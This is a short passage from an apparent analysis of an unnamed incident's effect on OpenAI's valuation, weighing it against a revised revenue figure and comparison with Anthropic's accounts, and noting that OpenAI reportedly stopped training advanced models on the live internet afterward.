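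Even if the incident caused the whole difference between the two valuations, it set OpenAI back by about 11 points, and only once. A company would have to suffer 26 setbacks of that size, and its rivals none, to fall from half of an industry to 5%. More likely explanations for the difference are that OpenAI had lowered its own figure for annualized revenue from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting, and that investors could compare it with the accounts Anthropic had just published.

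According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news reports, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet within five months of the incident. It was still raising billions of dollars at the time.
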